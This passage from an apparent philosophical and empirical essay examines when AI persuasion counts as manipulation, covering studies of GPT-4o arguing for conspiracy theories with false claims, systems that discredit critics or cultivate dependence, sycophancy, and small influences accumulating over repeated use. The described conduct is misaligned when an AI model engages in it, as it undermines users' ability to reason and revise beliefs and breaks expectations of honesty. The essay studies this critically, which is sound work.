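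The brief cases are similar. The neighbour's reasons were no worse because the listener forgot them, and most of the change in opinion after AI conversations about policy also fades. The user may have forgotten the farewell by morning, but it still worked by making her feel guilty about leaving. In each column, how long an influence lasts affects how much good or harm it does, but not whether it was manipulative.

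### Evidence that separates the cases better

An observer can learn much more from the accuracy of the claims. In a study by Costello and colleagues, 22.8% of the main factual claims made by the standard version of GPT-4o were false when it argued for a conspiracy theory, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. As a rough illustration, suppose that manipulative and legitimate conversations contain falsehoods at these rates, and that the prior probability of manipulation is 20%. Finding that one randomly chosen claim is false would raise that probability to about 56%, but finding that it is true would lower it only to about 17%, so an observer should check several claims. Honest sources also make mistakes, and true claims can still mislead by what they leave out.

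Asking the persuaded person is less useful. In the first experiment, people rated the system's arguments as stronger if they had heard it argue for a conspiracy theory than if they had heard it argue against one (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale). The two groups thought the system was about equally unbiased.

A developer can also remove the suspected fault and see how much of the effect remains. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the increase in belief when it argued for a conspiracy theory shrank from 11.9 points to about 4.6. The decrease when it argued against one hardly changed, from 12.9 points to 11.0. Much of the increase evidently depended on inaccurate claims. A developer can test for concealment in the same way, by telling people the system's aim. The debunking conversations still worked when people were told. In those experiments, Costello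 and colleagues also found that larger changes were linked more to facts and arguments than to rapport or storytelling in participants' own explanations.

A person's response to new evidence is also informative, but resistance alone is ambiguous, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts it in people who have thought carefully. A better test would give some persuaded voters a strong argument against the charge and others a weak one. If support falls by 8 points after the strong argument and by 1 after the weak one, the voters are still weighing reasons. If it falls by 1 point after either, they may have learned to dismiss critics whatever they say. The test would not settle whether such resistance is part of what makes an influence manipulative. The check on accuracy is still needed, since voters who reasoned well from invented figures would pass this test.

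### The care owed beforehand

If an influence turns out to be wrongful, more is at stake the longer its effects last. In the invented example, a lasting effect had a 16% chance of coming from manipulation and a brief one a 23% chance. If lasting effects continue for 24 months and brief ones for one month, the expected duration of wrongful influence is about 3.8 months for a lasting effect and 0.23 months for a brief one. The expected duration is nearly 17 times as long for the lasting effect, even though that effect is less likely to have come from manipulation.

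Anyone who expects to have a lasting influence has more reason to take care, even if their intentions are good. Suppose that each month of wrongful influence costs a user $5, and that checking a system's claims costs $3 per conversation and prevents half of this harm. The check would prevent about $9.50 of harm per conversation if the effects last and about 57 cents if they are brief, so it would be worth paying for only if they last.

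The developer has to decide on such checks before anyone can measure how long the effects last. It can roughly predict their duration from whether the subject matters to users personally, whether the system encourages them to work through the arguments, and how often they will come back. A system that helps people decide whether to stop taking a medicine probably needs more checking before its first conversation than one that recommends films.

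## Does an influence become manipulative when it resists later reconsideration?

Along with its claims about traffic, the AI system may have taught the voter that opponents of the congestion charge always lie. Her lasting support for the charge might then come from that lesson rather than from careful thought. One could argue that the system manipulated her because it left her unable to reconsider. None of the main philosophical accounts of manipulation makes this a condition, which leaves the question of what it would add to them.

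### Four accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), this means influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On this account, the system manipulated the voter if she mistook a one-sided case for a neutral summary. But open guilt trips still seem manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, a trick that buyers may fully recognize. Defenders of the account can reply that someone who knows about the pressure and gives in has made her own decision, perhaps for bad reasons.

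In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that to manipulate people is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye is manipulative because she has done nothing to feel guilty about. In Noggle's original version, the influencer must believe the result is faulty, so someone who sincerely passes on a false rumour isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers hold that the result must actually be faulty. In a 2025 book Noggle extends the idea to nagging and other pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

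On Klenk's account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. *(Online) Manipulation*, an earlier statement of the view, calls this careless influence. Klenk now prefers "indifference", since manipulators often plan with great care. The account suits software because the account need not refer to intentions. Suppose a company automatically tests thousands of replies and keeps the ones that bring in the most subscribers. Even if nobody at the company wanted to trick anyone, each reply stays in use because it brings in subscribers, whether or not it gives them a reason to subscribe.

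In his later work on manipulation, Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection. This makes manipulation a matter of degree, but it doesn't specify how much engagement is sufficient. For example, the voter given forty factual claims in ten minutes has plenty to reflect on but very little time to do it.

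All four accounts concern how an influence works, or what it is for, when it occurs. An observer who knew everything about the conversation and the company could apply them without waiting to see what the voter thinks a year later.

### Where a value came from

Later reflection has a larger role in theories of autonomy, which are about when a person's desires and values are her own. John Christman argues that this depends on how she came to have them. On his view, a desire is not autonomous if she would feel alienated from it after reflecting on that history, in the sense of wanting to disown it. She need not be pleased about where it came from. Christman also requires that nothing distorts the reflection, so approval given in terror would not count. For the man whose companion app turned him against his friends, the dislike fails this test if he would want to be rid of it once he knew how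 he came by it.

Alfred Mele uses more drastic cases, and *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, by De Marco and Cyr, opens with two of them. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholehearted about it, and he deliberately hardened himself until he felt no pity. Sally is a kind woman until psychologists replace her values with Chuck's while she sleeps. Mele supposes that victims in cases like hers cannot shed the implanted values, at least for the time being. He holds that Chuck is responsible for what he does and that Sally is not, because the psychologists bypassed her control over her own mind.

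Chuck may be just as stuck with his values as Sally is with hers. They differ in how they got that way, so even in Mele's theory, whether a value is fixed is not all that matters. De Marco and Cyr also mention variations in which a natural force replaces the manipulator. If a brain injury had given Sally the same values, she would have lost just as much control, but nobody would have manipulated her. Being unable to reconsider can therefore be a misfortune even when no one has been manipulated.

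It is unclear how far these cases apply to a chat about traffic policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "global" manipulation, which reprograms most of a person's mind, from ordinary manipulation, and says that few philosophers have explored how the two are related. The voter has kept nearly all of her values, so if the system has done something comparable to her, it has done so on only one subject and through conversation.

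### Disabling the means of revision

The effect of an influence can survive reconsideration without the influence being manipulative. A pupil who understands the proof that there is no largest prime number will believe it for life, whatever anyone tells her, and her teacher did not manipulate her. This rules out the simplest version of the proposal, on which an influence is manipulative if its effect survives reconsideration. That version would also make manipulation depend on later accidents. Two voters might have word-for-word identical conversations with the system, after which one marries a persuasive opponent of the charge and changes her mind. On the simple version, the system manipulated only the voter who did not change her mind.

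A better version of the proposal is that an influence wrongs a person if it damages her ability to revise her beliefs, without good grounds and in a way that protects what it has taught her. To revise a belief, she has to come across evidence against it, give that evidence about the weight it deserves, and trust her own judgement enough to act on the result. An influence can do this damage in the first ten minutes, so an observer does not have to wait a year to judge it. The mathematics teacher does not wrong the pupil by this standard, because a pupil who can follow the proof could also follow a demonstration that it contained a mistake.

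Klenk discusses "roach motels", services that are easy to join and tiring to cancel. A belief that comes with instructions for dismissing its critics is similar, except that the person who holds it does not want to give it up.

C. Thi Nguyen's work on echo chambers shows how such instructions operate. Nguyen distinguishes an echo chamber from an epistemic bubble, in which people don't hear the other side. Someone can burst a bubble by showing its members what they have missed. In an echo chamber, members have learned in advance to distrust outsiders, so they can hear the other side every day and not be swayed. If their leaders have also predicted attacks from outsiders, each attack confirms the prediction.

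A short calculation shows how this differs from ordinary confidence. Suppose the voter thinks it 80% likely that the charge will cut traffic, and then reads a newspaper report that it will not. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after = odds before × P(report | charge works) / P(report | charge fails)

If she trusts the newspaper, she might think there is a 20% chance of such a report if the charge works and an 80% chance if it fails. The report then lowers her odds that the charge works from 4:1 to 1:1. If the AI system has convinced her that newspapers criticise the charge whatever the facts, the two chances are equal and the report doesn't change her confidence. If it has convinced her that newspapers criticise a policy most when it is likely to succeed, she might put the chances at 90% if the charge works and 60% if it fails, and the report makes her more confident. The table also includes a voter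 who trusts the newspapers but starts out 99% sure that the charge works. Its figures are for reports that are independent of each other.

| Voter | Before | After one report | After three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, trusts the newspapers | 80% | 50% | 6% |
| 80% sure, thinks they criticise regardless | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% sure, thinks they attack what works | 80% | 86% | 93% |
| 99% sure, trusts the newspapers | 99% | 96% | 61% |

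After one report, the voter who began 99% sure has hardly changed her belief, and a survey might class her as resistant. But she does respond to evidence, and a few more reports would change her mind. The voter who thinks newspapers attack what works was much less sure to begin with, but no number of reports would change her mind.

That voter reasons correctly from what the system told her about newspapers. Nguyen likewise thinks that someone brought up in an echo chamber may reason well from a bad starting point. Accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason therefore have trouble with such cases. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, raises a related worry that the designer of a nudge can rely on people to reason well and still lead them to the designer's own ends.

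Governments can protect their influence in the same way. In his lectures on paternalism, Sunstein grants that nudges "may even be self-insulating", because they can change the public beliefs that people would otherwise use to challenge them. His remedy, public scrutiny, depends on timing. People who comment on a health campaign before it starts can still judge it by their old beliefs. After five years, a successful campaign may have persuaded many of the commenters to dismiss its critics.

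The improved proposal adds least to two of the four accounts, Noggle's and Klenk's. Noggle's already covers unwarranted distrust of newspapers, which is a faulty attitude. Klenk's already covers a system that discredits critics because this keeps users persuaded, since such a system is indifferent to whether users have good reasons. The proposal adds more to the hidden-influence account, because a warning about newspapers can be open. It also adds something to Sunstein's, because a conversation might fully engage the voter's reflection today while making her less able to reflect next month.

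The accounts differ most clearly when the influencer is sincere. Suppose a father believes that all doctors lie and brings up his daughter to believe it too. He does not manipulate her on Noggle's original version, and probably not on Klenk's either, since he is trying to show her what he takes to be good reasons. Yet she may be as closed to medical advice as if a fraudster had taught her. It seems more natural to say that he has done her a serious wrong than that he has manipulated her. Anne Barnhill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks that agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the charge and asking whether it is objectionable. On that approach, preventing someone from revising a belief deserves its own test, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

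### Hard cases

The words "without good grounds" are hard to apply to good education. Schools discredit some sources in advance when they teach children to distrust horoscopes and miracle cures. They can defend this by pointing out that these sources are unreliable, so the lesson makes pupils better at weighing evidence. But someone has to decide which warnings are justified, and the father in the last example was sure that his were, so the test is less neutral than it looked. A partial check is to ask whether the teaching also equips pupils to find their teachers' mistakes. A class that learns how to tell a good trial from a bad one can use that skill to challenge the school's own health advice.

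Manipulation also need not make someone less able to reconsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that improves her powers of critical reflection. The student may end up better able to reconsider everything, including whether she should have taken the course. If the teacher did wrong, it was for some reason other than weakening her ability to reconsider.

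Two people might convert to the same faith with the same conviction. One keeps up her old friendships and joins a congregation that discusses doubts. The other joins a group that treats doubt as a temptation and discourages him from seeing outsiders. Only the second group fails the test, which seems right. But many respectable traditions regard some doubts as temptations, and a believer may say that constantly reopening the question is incompatible with faith, much as constantly reviewing one's options is incompatible with marriage. That is a fair reason not to reopen the question every week, but it does not justify cutting a member off from anyone who might help him reconsider.

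A therapist may teach a depressed woman that the thought "nobody likes me" is a symptom and that she should give it little weight when it returns. This discredits her own mind as a source in advance, but it is defensible because the thought is a poor guide to what others feel, and because she can check this by meeting people. If the therapist extended nearly the same method to criticism of himself, treating her disagreement with him as another symptom, she would have no way to find out that he was wrong.

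L. A. Paul's transformative experiences are harder to classify. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. In her best-known example, a person can become a vampire, and everyone who has done so is delighted and would never go back. Becoming a parent may permanently change a woman's priorities, and she may be unable to imagine her old indifference to children. But nothing has discredited her critics or weakened her judgement, so under the improved proposal, a friend who honestly encouraged her did nothing wrong. The friend would have done wrong by hiding what parenthood was like for those who regretted it.

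In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to bind her against her own later wishes. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and told them to ignore any order to untie him. Some people with bipolar disorder similarly ask doctors in writing to treat them during an episode even if they refuse at the time. Such a contract deliberately prevents reversal, but it can be a good use of a person's freedom. She asks for it while she is well, knows what she is giving up, and gives it up for a limited time and purpose. The ropes also restrict only what Ulysses does, so he can still decide that his plan was foolish.

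Consent therefore has to be part of the proposal, but people cannot give it by accident. Someone who signs up for an AI system that "keeps you on track" with a diet has agreed to reminders when she is tempted, but not to being persuaded that her doctor is incompetent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates his friend when she is tempted to return to an abusive partner she has decided to leave. If she had asked him beforehand to do whatever it took, his conduct would be much easier to defend. Without that request, he is supporting her earlier decision by means she never agreed to, and it would have been better to find another way.

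### When the influence produces its own approval

A person's approval of a change may be a product of the influence that caused it, so asking her afterwards whether she is glad of the change is an unreliable test, even though it respects her authority over her own life. In Mele's story, psychologists have replaced the values with which Sally might have objected. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, thinks it over, finds that the desire fits all her other values, and concludes that she has finally understood morality. Similarly, Paul's vampires all recommend becoming a vampire, but they judge the change by the tastes they have as vampires.

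This causes difficulty for Christman's test too. He can say that Sally's reflection does not count because something has distorted it, but he then needs a way to recognise distortion that does not depend on her approval. Otherwise he would have to ask whether she approves of how she came to approve, and so on without end.

Later approval is informative only to the extent that bad influences fail to produce it. Suppose 90% of people later approve of changes that came about through good reasons, and 30% approve of changes that came about through pressure. Approval is then good evidence that a change came about through good reasons. If the pressure also changes the standards by which people judge, the second figure might be 85%, and approval would be almost no evidence.

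Later disapproval has the same weakness. A man who leaves a strict religious group may join a circle of former members who teach him to see his whole past as brainwashing. His new view may be correct, but he also reached it under influence. Someone who trusts only former members is choosing one set of influences over another.

### Whose judgement should count?

One remedy is to ask whether the person would have accepted the influence before it began. This avoids the circularity and works well for Ulysses, who foresaw exactly how his wishes would change, but it works badly for someone who could not have known what she would learn. A man prejudiced against immigrants would reject any change that made him like them, and a teenager bored by poetry would reject a course that might teach him to love it. The earlier self's verdict is also a product of earlier influences. It helps to ask the earlier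 self about kinds of influence instead of results. The voter might not have welcomed becoming a supporter of the charge, but she would probably have agreed that accurate evidence should be able to change her mind.

Philosophers often turn instead to an informed self, an imagined version of the person who knows all the relevant facts, including how the change came about. This is an improvement for beliefs. If the voter would drop her support on learning which of the 40 claims were false and what the system had left out, we have good reason to think it misled her. The informed self is much less help for values, because someone has to decide which values it has. Sally could learn everything about the psychologists and still thank them if she kept her new values. She would be horrified if she had her old ones back, but then her earlier self would be judging.

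A similar problem arises for AI systems that aim to satisfy people's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that it is unclear what this aim means once a person's preferences change. They propose that a general-purpose AI system should meet the standards of a good assistant. On such a view, changing a user's preferences would not be acceptable just because she liked the result. It is a further question whether a system's objective could include a rule about endorsement.

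The third remedy is to judge only the process, by asking whether the influence gave accurate reasons and left the person able to weigh others. This avoids the circle because no version of her has to approve. But a standard for good processes needs its own defence, and a narrow one will miss some manipulation. Parmer's worry applies to an observer who checks only whether the voter reasoned well. That observer would approve the conversation that taught her to dismiss newspapers, because her reasoning was valid. The observer also has to check what her reasoning was based on, including whether the warning about newspapers was true and why the system gave it.

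The process seems the best place to start, at least for conversations about matters of fact, but the two imagined selves are still useful checks. An otherwise objectionable process may be acceptable if the earlier self asked for the influence. If an informed self would reject the result, the observer has probably overlooked a problem.

### Three conversations

Suppose the voter asks an AI system whether the congestion charge would hurt local shops, and by the end of the conversation she supports the charge. The system could have led her to this view in several ways.

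In the first conversation it tells her that takings rose in one city with a charge and fell slightly in another. It names both reports, explains why it finds the first more convincing, and says that a longer study could change its answer. She can open the reports, show them to a shopkeeper, or compare them with whatever she reads next year. If she still supports the charge then, that is no reason for suspicion. The system could still have chosen the reports selectively, so an observer should check what it omitted. If the company includes sources only because tests showed that users agree more when they see a link, the influence is manipulative by Klenk's criterion, even though the voter can easily reconsider.

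In the second conversation the system makes the same claims about shops, then adds that she will see a lot of criticism of the charge, all of it from people paid by the car industry. If this is false, the system has already wronged her, even if she never comes across a critic. If it is partly true, the system could help her weigh the criticism by telling her that a particular report had industry funding and where to confirm this, but telling her that every critic is corrupt gives her a reason to stop weighing it. It also matters whether the system mentions who paid for the studies on its own side.

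In the third conversation, the system influences the voter without discrediting anyone. It says that these studies are confusing, reminds her that she has misread statistics before, and offers to tell her what to make of anything else she reads. She can look at as many sources as she likes, but she will rely on the system to interpret them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar tactic, making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the influencer's, and notes that it is commonly called gaslighting. Such an offer can be reasonable. Most people sensibly rely on a doctor to interpret a scan, and the voter may be bad at statistics. But a good doctor explains what she can and does not mind a second opinion. If the system exaggerates the voter's mistakes, or keeps making the offer because doing so increases use, it is cultivating dependence.

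It would take testing to show whether any of this weakens her ability to reconsider. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and his co-authors, makes this point about loss of autonomy from manipulative technology in general. An experiment could randomly assign people to the three conversations and later show everyone the same article against the charge, attributed to a newspaper for half of them and to a university for the other half. If support fell by 7 points under either name after the first conversation, but by 7 under the university's and only 1 under the newspaper's after the second, the warning would have made people discount the article when it came from the newspaper. To test for dependence, the researchers could ask people to assess the article alone and then with the system's help. People from the third conversation might judge it as accurately as anyone when working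 alone but trust their answer so little that they drop it as soon as the system disagrees.

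## Can many small influences add up to a change that is hard to undo?

A voter who relies on an AI system to interpret what she reads will keep going back to it. Suppose she asks it about local news once a week, and each conversation makes her half a point more favourable to the congestion charge on a scale from 0 to 100. Each conversation easily passes both tests, because she can skip it and half a point is hardly worth resisting or undoing. But if none of the effect faded, she would move 26 points in a year, more than twice as far as in the single conversation that took her from 42 to 54.

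The company might not notice either. Under the assumptions used earlier for the trial of corrections, it would need about 14,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of half a point after one conversation.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give a more personal example in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. A man repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges his distress and offers a plausible interpretation, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same account until he finds it hard to consider any other. The case is imagined, but it supports their point that a sample of acceptable replies does not show that a system is safe for sustained use.

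Accumulation can also be welcome. Someone who learns a language with an assistant's help changes in small steps and wants them to add up.

### How small pushes add up

A simple model needs only two numbers. Let r be the share of the accumulated shift that survives each week, and d the new push. Then

shift next week = r × shift this week + d

The shift grows until the amount that fades each week equals the new push, which happens at

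d / (1 − r)

If a push adds 0.5 points a week and a fraction r of the existing shift carries over from one week to the next, the shift eventually levels off. With r = 0.9, it fades by 10% a week and levels off at 0.5/0.1 = 5 points. With r = 0.98, it fades by 2% a week and levels off at 0.5/0.02 = 25 points.

The value of r also determines how quickly the voter would recover if she stopped using the system. Half of the shift would fade in about seven weeks if r is 0.9 and in about 34 weeks if r is 0.98. Slower fading therefore makes the total shift both larger and harder to undo.

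The one-month follow-up of conversations about British politics implies a weekly r of about 0.8, at which the voter's shift would level off at only 2.5 points. But no single r fits both that result and the ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, just as no constant half-life does. The flattening curve described earlier fits both. In that curve, 14% of each push lasts and the rest halves every 17 days, so each half-point push adds a lasting 0.07 points and the total keeps growing.

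| Weekly conversations | r = 0.9 | r = 0.98 | 14% lasts, the rest halves every 17 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 52 (one year) | 5.0 | 16.3 | 5.4 |
| 260 (five years) | 5.0 | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Levels off at | 5 | 25 | No limit below the end of the scale |

The five-year figure in the last column assumes that the lasting part of the effect persists for years, although nobody has tracked it for more than ten months. It also assumes that a half-point push fades the same way as a 13-point one. Even so, the table shows that a small lasting part can matter more in the long run than the rapid fading of the rest. If the voter quit after a year, the last column implies that about 3.6 of her 5.4 points would remain.

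### What the model leaves out

People may get used to a message. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that both people and AI systems changed their positions less and less as a conversation went on, and that both usually stopped changing them after about 20 turns. If something similar happens across conversations, each push will be smaller than the last. With a 10% drop each time, the voter's shift would peak at about 3.4 points after 19 or 20 weeks and then decline, even with r = 0.98, instead of climbing toward 25.

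Other influences may push in the opposite direction. If a neighbour who opposes the charge moves the voter back by 0.4 points a week, the net push is 0.1 points, and the shift levels off at 1 or 5 points instead of 5 or 25. This protection depends on her continuing to talk to the neighbour.

The voter's own requests could have the opposite effect. As she warms to the charge, she may ask more questions that invite favourable answers. Suppose that every point she has already moved adds g points to the next push. The shift then levels off at

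d / (1 − r − g)

With r = 0.9 and g = 0.05, the shift reaches 10 points instead of 5. With g = 0.08 it reaches 25, the same as if the voter forgot much more slowly. If g is 0.1 or more, the shift continues until she reaches the end of the scale or something else stops her. Whether small influences stay small may therefore depend less on the size of each push than on how strongly the voter and the system reinforce each other.

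### Agreement

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, call the mutual influence between a user and an AI system "entanglement". They suggest that the two can adapt to each other until the user considers fewer alternatives and grows more confident without learning anything new. They define drift as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, toward a state the person would not usually reach alone. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no new data, but existing experiments support some of the links in the framework.

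People like AI systems that agree with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) told GPT-5 to take one side of a controversial topic and had 1,000 people discuss the topic with it for a few minutes. Participants found the system more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings, so training could reward a system for agreeing too readily, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

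A system can also change opinions without being told to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions even without such instructions, while a control group's opinions hardly changed. The direction and size of the shift depended on the stance.

Careful reasoning may not be enough protection. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, describes a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which a perfectly rational user, without emotions or social needs, could still come to believe something false. A calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose the voter is 60% sure that the charge will cut traffic, and assumes the system is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Five agreeing replies raise her odds from 1.5:1 to 48:1, a probability of about 98%. But if the system would have agreed with her either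 way, those replies are not evidence that she is right.

Sycophantic advice also seems to affect how people treat each other. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cheng and colleagues found such advice made people less willing to act considerately in conflicts, and that Ibrahim and colleagues found longer exposure lowered satisfaction with human company. The second result is closer to evidence of drift because it comes from repeated use.

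### Memory

A system that remembers earlier conversations could strengthen the loop further. Li and colleagues point out that memory can carry mistaken assumptions about the user from one session to the next, as well as useful preferences. They call the closer connection between observing a user, adapting to her and influencing her again "feedback-loop tightening" and present it as a hypothesis.

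Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested part of it. In their trial, 992 people talked with an AI system about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a system that had summaries of their earlier conversations, one that had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, or one that had no information about them.

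Personalisation made little difference to most outcomes. It did not increase people's regret about sharing information or make them accept more of the system's impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Their confidence in their own abilities was much the same in all three groups. Closeness to the system rose by about 0.15 points a session whether or not the system knew anything about the person. Memory added an estimated 0.03 points to that rise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.09, so it did not double the rate at which people grew closer to the system, but the trial could have missed a smaller effect.

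Memory also had little time to have an effect, because on the last day the system could draw on only four earlier conversations. Even so, there were hints of an effect. With memory, the amount of personal information people shared grew faster over the week, and people accepted slightly more of the system's plausible suggestions. The researchers did not correct these exploratory results for the number of comparisons they made, so a longer trial would have to confirm them.

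### Choices and wording

An influence can also affect which influences a person encounters next. Media researchers call this a reinforcing spiral, in which people choose content that fits their interests, the content changes those interests, and they then choose differently. A man who asks an AI companion for advice about his friends may enjoy the conversation and spend his next free evening with the companion, so his friends have fewer chances to offer another view.

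Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether one experience changes the next choice. People said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI system or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI system said they would choose AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that such choices are path-dependent, meaning that earlier experiences shape later choices.

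Most of the gap of nearly 25 points came from people who talked to another person and became more willing to do so again, not from people who spent five minutes with an AI system. The group sizes behind the reported tests imply that about 68% of the people assigned to AI had preferred it beforehand, so their preference hardly changed. Among people assigned to a human, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. This is encouraging for reversibility, since one short conversation with a stranger shifted preferences back toward people, at least for the rest of the session.

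Writing tools influence people in another way, because the user adopts the suggested words as her own. The best-known example is the experiment on biased writing suggestions described earlier, which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023. It measured a 13-point change in opinion about social media, but after only one writing task and with a much older system. If the voter uses such a tool every day, she might accept a phrase in one email and defend it in the next. Suggestions could plausibly accumulate this way, but the experiment did not test that.

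In a 2024 study, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained AI systems on slightly biased human judgements, such as whether faces looked sad or happy, and the systems exaggerated the bias. People who then worked with a biased system became more biased themselves. This is good evidence that a small bias can grow as it passes between people and machines. The result may not carry over to someone discussing politics with an AI system for a year, which is very different from judging faces in a laboratory.

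### Four weeks of conversations

The longest randomised trials of repeated use discussed here lasted about four weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing.

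Over the four weeks, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. The regression coefficient for each change was −0.02, on scales with ranges of three and five points. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Comparisons between randomly assigned groups avoid that problem, and the differences they found were also small. After adjusting for how long people chatted, those assigned personal topics ended 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but 0.06 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Dependence was low at the first reading, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the researchers took that reading after a week of use, so they would have missed any earlier increase.

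People who chatted with the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is consistent with accumulation, but the researchers did not assign how long people chatted. Someone whose friend had just moved away might have chatted more because they had become lonelier.

Shi and colleagues analysed the trial by Fang and colleagues for a new outcome, changes in preference. They report that daily conversations with AI increased people's preference for discussing personal matters with AI rather than humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Because both analyses use the same trial, this finding does not independently confirm the earlier results.

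*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives stronger evidence that a design feature can have growing effects. Its trials, with 3,534 participants, varied how strongly an AI system sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking systems less, but signs of attachment and the wish for future AI companionship increased. Moderately relationship-seeking systems produced the most attachment, which contradicts the simple model's assumption that a stronger push always has a larger effect.

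These trials concern feelings and habits more than opinions. The four-week *Talk2AI* data set, from 770 Italian adults, comes closer to the voter's case. But the paper describing the data reports no results on whether opinions drifted, and the design would make such results hard to interpret. The study had no group without AI, and only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four weekly sessions. Participants also reported after each session how much their opinion had changed, rather than rating the same statement before and after. People often misremember their earlier views, so four small reported changes may not add up to the actual change.

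### A week of real conversations

Trials show what happens when researchers ask people to use AI, but not how people use it on their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used other AI models to judge whether each conversation could distort the user's view of reality or lead her to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because the transcript usually does not show what the user went on to believe or do.

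Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the assistant might confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, that they had taken an action that did not reflect their values. Sharma and colleagues found no such signs for moral judgements, though users may never mention a regret to the assistant.

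In conversations where the assistant risked distorting the user's view of reality, the risk usually grew as the assistant endorsed more beliefs or the user's story became more elaborate. Most often, the assistant agreed with what the user already believed rather than inventing something new. Sharma and colleagues suggest that effects could also build up across conversations, since someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in circumstances that reflect it.

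Their study could not test that idea, because it judged each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. A rate of 0.076% means 76 severe conversations in every 100,000. Those could be 76 people having one each, or one person having all 76, and accumulation would be a serious concern mainly in the second case. A study of severe conversations can also easily overlook mild problems, such as an assistant failing to correct a mistaken statistic, and small pushes of the kind the voter receives would mostly look mild.

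In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The assistant may have changed, users may have come to trust it more, or different people may have been leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any model. They also found that users rated conversations with this potential higher than average, so a company that relied on ratings might not notice a problem.

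### Telling drift from other changes

Suppose that support for the congestion charge rises over a year among people who discuss local news with an AI system. The system may have caused this, but the council may also have published good results from another city that year. Researchers could not tell how much of the rise the system caused without comparing these people with similar people who do not use it.

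The same problem affects the trial by Akbulut and colleagues. After five days, participants in all three groups found it more acceptable to seek friendship from chatbots and to share intimate information with them. Repeated use is a likely cause, but everyone had also spent a week answering questions about chatbots, and no group answered the questions without using a chatbot.

Researchers would have difficulty keeping such a group away from AI for a year. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults said they used AI every day. People who avoid AI may still be influenced by it through people who use it. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest, for example, that one person's AI-supported certainty about politics could lower the standard of evidence in a whole household. If that happened in the control group, the trial would underestimate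 the system's effect.

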